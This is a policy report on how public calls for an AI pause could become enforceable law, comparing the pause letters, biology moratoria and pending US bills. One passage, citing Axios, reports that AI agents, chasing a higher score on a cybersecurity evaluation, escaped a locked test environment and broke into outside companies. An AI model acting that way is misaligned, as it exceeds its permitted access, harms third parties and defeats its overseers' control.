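# Turning calls for an AI pause into enforceable law

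## What do pause calls ask for, and what must a law add?

A pause call is a public statement asking that some part of the development of artificial intelligence (AI) stop, slow down or become illegal. Since March 2023, researchers, company employees, executives and members of the public have signed several. Pause calls have no legal force. They don't define an offense, give regulators the power to investigate or set penalties. Members of the US Congress introduced bills in 2026 that try to add these elements, and some legislatures have already passed narrower laws on the most advanced systems. Both the bills and the laws depend on choices that pause calls mostly leave open.

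### Basic concepts

Most of these calls concern training, in which a developer runs very large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can work out this figure before training starts, but has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

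A frontier model is one at or near the leading edge of capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines frontier systems as those that may threaten national and international security and whose training runs are larger than any yet carried out, then 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold rises with each new record, which makes it harder for companies to plan.

Artificial superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, though the wording varies even within one campaign. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the same institute,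 requires only that the system outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at only three quarters of such tasks would meet the second definition but not the first. The difference hardly matters in a petition, but a company facing prosecution would make it central to its defense.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement, though here too usage differs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention,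 which is not yet possible. A ban would cover current work at several companies under the first meaning, but no current work under the second.

Statutes, agency regulations and voluntary commitments also need to be distinguished. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. An agency regulation is a more detailed rule that a government body writes under a power granted by statute, and it also binds companies. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, which it can usually withdraw. For example, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing a frontier model and using it in research on future models, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic can shorten or abandon its own wait at any time, but if Congress wrote the longer one into a statute, the company would need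 a new act or a court ruling to escape it. Amodei argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

### Four calls, 2023 to 2026

The best-known pause call is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, 2023. It called on "all AI labs" to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit the results. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on March 29, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder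 Steve Wozniak. By May 5 there were 27,565, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter text. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until the public strongly supports going ahead and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and keep the technology under control. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports signatories ranging from Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to the political strategist Steve Bannon. By July 2026 the text had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Russell, a signatory quoted by Hardin, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

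The third text, "Pacing the Frontier", came from employees inside the industry and was published on July 28, 2026. It used a milder term, pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. The signers wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text and reported 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8 percent of its staff as listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (1.9 percent).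 Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Amodei both signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) accurately describes the letter as a request for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary; the signers did not ask any company to act. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presents the same letter as an appeal to slow development so that safety could catch up. The first reading would lead to a law that funds research, and the second to one that restricts companies.

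Amodei's September essay has a single author and goes further. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities, but also that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer, access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
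- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed and also promised embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also backed Amodei, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This idea is much narrower than that of Amodei, who worries about what happens inside companies before release. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto counted Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, among the supporters. He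 also reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

### Why the texts are short

Organizers keep such statements brief so that people who disagree about a great deal can still sign. The institute presents its 2025 text as a "succinct statement" meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Adding details such as a compute figure or a schedule of fines would lose signatures. Mowshowitz makes the fullest case for this approach in discussing the employees' letter. He argues that the letter asked only for preparation and left the worst dangers undescribed, which made room for people who saw no need to act yet or had no settled view of the risks. He would have gone further himself but thought the compromise was a good one.

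Two OpenAI employees with different views on stopping AI development signed the same paragraph. Micah Carroll wrote that the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". A legislator who tried to turn the paragraph into a legal duty could not satisfy both.

Some people who want stronger action also criticize broad wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the employees' letter clause by clause and objected to phrases such as "may need" and "emerging risks". He thought the public could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while the signatories had in mind machines that displace humanity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank with a more cautious position, reached a related conclusion. It found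 the term "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies and offered a narrower version with thresholds, which is covered later in the discussion of triggers.

### Eight questions for an enforceable duty

A law that turns any of these requests into a duty has to answer eight questions:

1. Whom does it bind? (These are its covered developers.)
2. Which AI models or systems fall within it? (These are its covered systems.)
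3. What act does it require or forbid?
4. What starts the duty? (A fact or event that does so is a trigger.)
5. What ends it? (This is the exit condition.)
6. How does a developer show that it has complied?
7. Who enforces the duty?
8. What is the penalty for a breach?

Of the calls for a pause, the 2023 letter comes closest to the form of an order. It addresses "all AI labs" in one sentence and "all key actors" in another. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrows this to "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models, but does not name them. A prosecutor, however, needs a specific legal person to charge. One large model may involve a parent company, a subsidiary that employs the engineers and a cloud provider that owns the chips, and the letter gives no basis for choosing among them.

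It is even harder to determine which systems the letter covers. "More powerful than GPT-4" doesn't specify a measure, and power might mean test scores, the number of parameters or training compute. Nine days after the letter's date, the institute's staff reworded the phrase as "larger than GPT-4", called training compute a good proxy for power, and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above "some threshold", but gave no number. Outsiders could not have derived one from GPT-4, because OpenAI's technical report on the model did not disclose its training compute. The two wordings also cover different models. If a developer used better data or methods to surpass GPT-4 with less compute, the letter would forbid that training run, but the reworded version would allow it. Under the letter's wording, a developer might also discover that it had broken the rule only after training, when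 the test results came in.

The forbidden act is clearer. Training stops, but other research and the use of systems already on the market may continue, as the institute's staff confirmed. Some cases remain doubtful, such as further training of GPT-4 itself. "Immediately" works well enough as the start of a promised pause, but a statute needs an effective date or a trigger. The fallback to a government moratorium has a trigger of sorts, since it applies if the labs cannot arrange a pause "quickly", but nobody is responsible for declaring that they have failed.

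The letter's only precise term is "at least 6 months", which sets only the earliest date the pause could end. If every lab had stopped on March 22, 2023, none could have resumed before September 22. The signatories hoped that the new protocols would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but they did not make this a condition for ending the pause. In late September, a lab could fairly have argued that it was free to resume, and a supporter of the letter could have answered that "at least" meant until the protocols were ready. The institute's staff conceded that the letter's wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

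The signatories asked for a "verifiable" pause but described no way to verify it. They did want governments to track large pools of computing power, which could help with verification, but they listed this among longer-term reforms for policymakers to pursue in parallel. The same list includes "new and capable regulatory authorities", so the natural enforcer did not yet exist. The signatories proposed no penalty for training during the pause. The letter mentions liability for harm that AI causes, but a company could break the pause without harming anyone.

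The institute's staff hoped that the proposal would "channel the political will" for the slower work of governance, and they did not claim to have drafted a bill. The proposal's gaps matter less when it is judged by that aim. The other three texts also have gaps, but in different places.

| Pause call | Who should act | What they should do | Systems | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | AI labs, or governments if the labs fail | Pause training | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Immediately | After at least 6 months |
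| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Not named | Prohibit development | Superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government | Support work on tools for pacing | "Automated AI development" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier companies, then governments | Admit embedded evaluators; agree on standards and speed limits | Frontier models | At once for Anthropic's evaluators | When safeguards are adequate and evaluators confirm it |

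The 2025 statement has the most explicit exit condition, but a court would struggle to apply either of its two requirements, scientific consensus and public buy-in. The institute's national poll found that 64 percent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A statute would have to specify whether a later poll with the opposite result counts as buy-in, or whether only a vote of Congress does. It would also have to name the scientists whose agreement counts as a consensus.

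Amodei's essay contributes most on the sixth question, since embedded evaluators are an actual method of checking. On the other questions it has drawn objections. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei runs the company that is currently winning the race he proposes to pace. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* complains that only rich, established firms could bear the burden of such rules, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. These objections are partly about motive, but they also point to problems a drafter can fix, for example with a size threshold that spares small firms and a rule on who chooses and pays the evaluator.

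In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) moved closer to legislation with what he called an early outline, which has five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to InfoCom, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests, and training or deployment could be blocked when capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

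### From letters to legislatures

After the 2023 letter, no major developer announced a six-month halt, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had proposed as a fallback. According to the institute's staff, in the same week as the letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI. The request to the commission is more instructive because it went to an existing agency with existing powers and concerned product releases, whereas the signatories wanted to pause training.

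Amodei now thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The signatories wanted the time used for shared safety protocols, but if he is right, those protocols may not have contained much. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted the letter, along with the 2025 statement, in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March 2026.

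The subject had reached Congress before the summer, and incidents in July made it more urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face. IFP noted that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less complex incidents.

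Legislation has moved more slowly than the statements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described it on November 30 as largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead. Stanton expected this to change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, though the White House might resist. Some members of Congress already want more than pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to Amodei's second essay within hours by pointing to a bill he wrote with Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

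## How did earlier calls for a scientific moratorium become binding?

In three fields of biology, scientists have asked their colleagues to stop some of their research, and governments have put binding limits on some of the same work. Instead of simply enacting the scientists' words, officials had to define the restricted work, find an existing power or ask a legislature for a new one, and decide when the restriction would end.

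| Field | What the rule covered | Lever | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (US, 1976) | DNA joined from different sources and able to copy itself in a cell | Research grants and contracts | Revision as evidence came in |
| Gain-of-function research (US, 2014) | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | New federal funding | Adoption of a new federal policy |
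| Heritable genome editing (US, 2015) | Trials using embryos with a heritable genetic change | Limit on what the drug regulator may spend | Expiry of the yearly budget act, unless Congress renews it |
| Heritable genome editing (Germany, 1990; China, 2021) | Altering human germ-line cells; implanting edited embryos | Criminal law | Repeal only |

### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two sources, joining the pieces outside any cell and putting the result into a host, usually a bacterium, which copies it. In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy appointed a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg, and its eleven members published a letter in the journal *Science* on July 26, 1974.

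*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first was building new plasmids (small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that could give a strain antibiotic resistance or toxins it did not already have. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. A biologist could tell from an experiment's plan whether it was covered, but an AI lab could not tell from its plans whether a new system would be "more powerful than GPT-4".

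The letter was less strict about when the deferral could end. Near the start, the deferral lasts until scientists have "better evaluated" the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. By the last paragraph, it lasts only until "attempts have been made" to evaluate the hazards and there is "some resolution" of the open questions, a condition researchers could claim to have met much sooner. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk. But they asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

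Many scientists protested, yet the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 150 people met at Asilomar in California, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and four attorneys. Their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists whether to end the pause as one of their particular concerns. They decided that most of the work could go ahead with suitable safeguards, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous to attempt.

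NIH used the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules while its own committee wrote stricter ones. After three competing drafts, the members voted item by item in December 1975. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who received the result, later described this as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, gives the fullest inside account). He held a public hearing and issued the Guidelines on June 23, 1976. They cover molecules made of DNA segments that someone has joined outside a cell and that can infect and replicate in some host. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six classes of experiment that researchers had to defer:

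- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from certain cancer viruses
- deliberately combining genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, if that could weaken a drug's use in medicine or farming
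- growing more than 10 liters of culture whose recombinant DNA is known to make harmful products, unless the NIH committee granted an exception

Everything else could proceed at a level of containment matched to the estimated hazard. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice to a sealed facility. Biological containment had three, and relied on host organisms too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the second biological level, the inserted DNA could have no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment. The third level added tests in animals. By January 1977 nobody had submitted a host for certification at that level, so experiments that depended on it could not start. A law that allows an activity only with a safeguard nobody has built yet has the same effect as a ban, and Fredrickson acknowledged in his decision statement that this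 requirement amounted to a moratorium on those experiments.

The Guidelines were binding because a laboratory that broke them would lose its NIH grants and contracts, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee and certify every year that it had reviewed the laboratory's facilities, procedures and training. NIH's grant reviewers then independently assessed how dangerous the proposed experiments were. NIH could require all this under its existing powers over research, without new legislation from Congress.

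The same choice left private laboratories out. Other federal agencies soon applied the Guidelines to the research they funded, and most companies said they would comply voluntarily. NIH had considered asking for a statute, which it thought would bring uniform coverage, enforcement and penalties, but would take a long time to pass and be hard to revise as knowledge grew. It also predicted that voluntary compliance with the Asilomar rules would erode, and Fredrickson recalled that by 1976 the rules were already "losing their hold" on scientists.

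In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the Guidelines to all US research. Members of the 1977–78 Congress introduced twelve bills, some with heavy penalties, and scientific organizations lobbied hard against them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, records that two of the bills cleared their committees but none reached the floor of either chamber. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, also failed. Several states and local governments passed their own rules, and supporters of a federal law disagreed over whether it should override stricter local ones.

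The definitions also caused problems. One part of the committee's draft seemed to forbid experiments that made *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, resistant to more drugs, while another part seemed to allow them. NIH decided that the prohibition did not apply because *E. coli* already acquires such resistance in nature. Fredrickson thought the Guidelines needed revision within six months, but NIH had written no procedure for changing them, and they barely changed for two and a half years. The version issued in December 1978 added a procedure that required NIH to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its committee discussed it in public.

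After that, the restrictions loosened quickly. In 1981 NIH exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies. The same year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. But in February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By then, a requirement to get advance approval for certain experiments had replaced the original six prohibitions.

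### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger property. The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or easier to catch, usually to learn whether it might evolve that way in nature. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts that two groups became known in 2012 for altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and that a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed.

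A second call came on July 14, 2014, after accidents with smallpox, anthrax and bird flu at leading US laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group (2014), which began with 18 scientists and other specialists, wrote that researchers should curtail experiments that create "potential pandemic pathogens" until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of risks, benefits and safer alternatives. The group suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point.

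Three months later, on October 17, the U.S. Government (2014) published a notice that replaced the open category of potential pandemic pathogens with three named viruses: influenza, SARS and MERS. The government would release no new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The test therefore depended on what a scientist could foresee when planning the work, and an unexpected result would not in itself have put a project in breach. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

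Officials also changed the condition for ending the pause. The Cambridge group wanted a credible assessment, but people could keep disputing whether one had taken place. Officials instead decided that the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research. The adoption of a policy has a clear date, which makes it a better legal condition, but this choice let the government decide when to end the pause it had imposed. Officials planned to finish in under a year and took more than three.

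NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, according to a Q&A that the U.S. Government (2014) issued that November. Work under existing contracts stopped, but scientists with existing grants or no federal money were only asked to pause. Francis Collins, then NIH director, told the *New York Times* in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that ten of them had later received exceptions.

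Naming the viruses settled some borderline cases. The pause did not cover computer modeling or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. Surveillance of natural influenza strains could continue unless scientists altered the strains in ways likely to make them more dangerous. The words "reasonably anticipated" were harder to apply. Viruses mutate constantly, and Arturo Casadevall, who had signed the Cambridge statement, told Scientific American that it was difficult to say how much deliberate mutation would cross the line. Funding officers decided grant by grant. That is manageable with 18 projects and a single funder, but a company facing a fine would want a written answer beforehand.

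The US health department ended the pause on December 19, 2017, with a framework for reviewing individual proposals before funding them. The framework replaced the list of three viruses with a broader category, enhanced pathogens that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and likely to cause serious illness or death. This category could include viruses nobody had thought of in 2014, but reviewers now had to predict how each pathogen would spread and how severe the illness would be.

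President Trump imposed another pause by executive order on May 5, 2025. He stopped federal funding for what the order calls dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a policy to replace one from 2024. Violators can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. As NIH had found in 1976, funding conditions don't reach research without federal money. The order also requires officials to draw up a strategy for that research, and to propose legislation if they lack the power to govern it.

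### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that children and their descendants inherit. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington, led by David Baltimore, declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favor. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence has nearly the same two conditions.

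That same month, Congress used a rider, a clause attached to the yearly budget act, to forbid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money on acknowledging any trial application that involves a human embryo with a heritable genetic modification. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA, and the trial may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The law then treats an application involving such an embryo as never received, so the 30 days never start, and a clinic that goes ahead anyway breaks the ordinary drug laws. Congress thus stopped privately funded trials without creating a new crime or agency.

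The rider does not specify any scientific condition that would end it. It lapses with each budget unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done year after year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

The rider's wording also covers mitochondrial replacement, which few people had in mind when they worried about designer babies. Doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with an egg that has another woman's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and have a little DNA of their own. The technique doesn't edit any genes, but the child can pass on the donor's mitochondrial DNA. The United Kingdom permitted it under license in 2015, but the rider blocks it in the United States. A New York doctor had an embryo made this way transferred to the mother in Mexico, and the baby was born in 2016.

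Other countries use criminal law. Germany's Embryo Protection Act, passed in 1990, long before today's editing tools existed, punishes the artificial alteration of human germ-line cells with up to five years in prison. China had only guidelines when the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and legislators then made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. That law took effect in March 2021.

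In March 2019, between He's announcement and his sentence, Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Berg and fifteen others called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use. They proposed that governments commit to a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself, with public notice and debate beforehand. They exempted laboratory research in which nobody transfers an embryo to a uterus. That line is easier to police than "reasonably anticipated", because a transfer either happens or doesn't. No treaty followed, and the binding rules are still national.

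### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference between recombinant DNA research and frontier AI is private funding. Fredrickson could threaten a university with the loss of its grants, but an AI company gets its money from investors and customers. The nearest equivalent to those grants is government purchasing contracts, which a company could decide to do without. The good record of voluntary compliance in the 1970s is also weak evidence about AI companies, because few companies were doing recombinant DNA research when industry promised to follow the Guidelines.

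The small number of frontier developers makes enforcement easier. NIH had to rely on a committee at every institution that used recombinant DNA, while an AI regulator could identify each covered developer. Having few developers helps less with passing a law. University scientists helped to stop all twelve bills in 1977 and 1978 without the resources of a large technology company.

AI law can set a limit on compute, which is measurable in a way that most of biology was not, although NIH's 10-liter limit of 1976 was similar. A laboratory could measure the volume before starting, and an inspector could check it. Investigators complained that they could handle larger volumes safely with special equipment, and AI developers can make the same complaint about a compute limit. NIH kept the limit but let its committee grant exceptions. It also applied the limit only to DNA already known to make harmful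 products, so volume was never the only measure of danger.

Someone could reject the whole analogy because the biologists deferred only a few types of experiment, for some months, while the rest of their field carried on. They could also study the hazard without creating it, for example by testing whether a weakened *E. coli* survived in the gut, whereas AI developers may learn what a more capable model can do only by training it. In that case, a halt would cut off the evidence needed to end it. Opponents of mandatory limits can add that the fears of 1974 look inflated in hindsight. Johnson wrote that by 1982 many believed the early risk estimates had been exaggerated, and Fredrickson allowed that people might someday regard the whole affair as a "social aberration".

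Fredrickson, by contrast, thought that uncertainty about a risk was a compelling reason for caution and that scientists should respond the same way next time. The history partly supports him. Regulators could relax the rules because most research had continued under containment and produced evidence. Much of the delay came from the lack of a revision procedure, and a drafter can supply one. This is a better argument for graded limits than for a complete halt. It also leaves the commercial problem unsolved, since none of the three restrictions stopped an industry from doing something that already earned it large revenues.

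The FDA rider shows that a legislature can block private work it does not fund. But the rider depends on an older law that requires a company to get the agency's permission before testing a product on people. US federal law requires no such permission to train an AI model, so Congress would have to create a permit requirement before it could block training in the same way.

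## What would the pause and ban bills prohibit?

Members of Congress have proposed three bills to restrict advanced AI, none of which has become law. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction of the buildings that house AI chips. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence, pause work on large models and then require a federal permit to build them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let companies train large models but not release them without taking part in federal testing.

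| Bill | What it would forbid | What would end the restriction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Building or upgrading AI data centers | A later law that expressly ends it | None, apart from conditions on future permits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538): ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Repeal only | Prison, fines, dissolution of companies |
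| The same act: pause | Training or changing models above 10²⁵ operations | A new department with full staff and clear rules | The act's penalties also cover the pause |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Releasing a large model without taking part in federal testing | Expiry of the program after seven years, unless Congress renews it | At least $1 million a day |

### A moratorium on data centers

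Sanders introduced S. 4214 in March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites the 2023 letter's fallback of a government moratorium. The letter's signatories wanted to stop training, but the bill would stop data center construction. The bill's findings, which give reasons for it but are not binding, help explain the difference. They list ten business leaders and scientists under the heading of catastrophic consequences, and six of the ten entries are at least partly about lost jobs.

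The U.S. Senate text defines an AI data center in two ways. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also qualifies, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A thousand racks drawing 20 kilowatts each would use 20 megawatts, not counting cooling.

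An inspector could check the megawatts and kilowatts against a site's electrical plans. However, these thresholds would cover a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecasts the weather, but not a 15-megawatt site full of AI chips. The bill would cover the smaller site only if the government persuaded a court that it works "at scale". The bill counts adjacent or connected sites under common control as one, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by building two 15-megawatt halls side by side, although it could build them in different towns.

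From the day of enactment, nobody could start or continue building an AI data center, or upgrade an existing one. This would slow the growth of computing power, but existing sites could keep running, and companies could use them to train models of any size. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but replacing old chips with new ones might count, because the definition of a data center includes its equipment.

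The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws to "ensure" that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that the affected communities can reject them.

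One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. This spares the courts from deciding whether a law "ensures" that nobody loses a job to AI, since the moratorium would continue until Congress ended it. It also makes the list of conditions less binding than it looks, because one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later one could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The moratorium would stay in force by default, whereas the FDA rider on embryo research lapses unless Congress renews it every year.

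The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. The secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on each data center, covering eleven subjects, including water use, noise and wages, but not the models trained there. The bill sets no fines and creates no crimes. The secretary could make future permits conditional on compliance, but that would put pressure only on companies that plan to build more sites.

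The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training or running models "at scale", to any country without laws comparable to those the bill calls on Congress to pass. The export ban would apply from the day of enactment, when the United States would not yet have such laws itself. An ally with strict AI safety rules would still lose access to US chips if it had no policy for sharing AI companies' wealth with the public.

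### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals with AI models directly. The ban applies based on what a system can do, and the pause based on the compute used to train it. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

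The pause would cover "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 200 billion parameters would reach this threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens. Because integer operations count, developers couldn't avoid the law by using chips that calculate in whole numbers. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

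During the pause described in The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that its developer had not yet released. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model.) Companies could keep selling models they had already released but could not change them. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in such a model might have to choose between leaving the flaw in place and withdrawing the model. A drafter could avoid this with an exception for safety repairs, though companies would then have an incentive to describe improvements as repairs.

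The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Courts could more easily tell whether the rules had been published than whether the department was fully staffed, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies and someone would have to decide how many are too many. The condition also gives the president a good deal of control, since a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write lenient rules.

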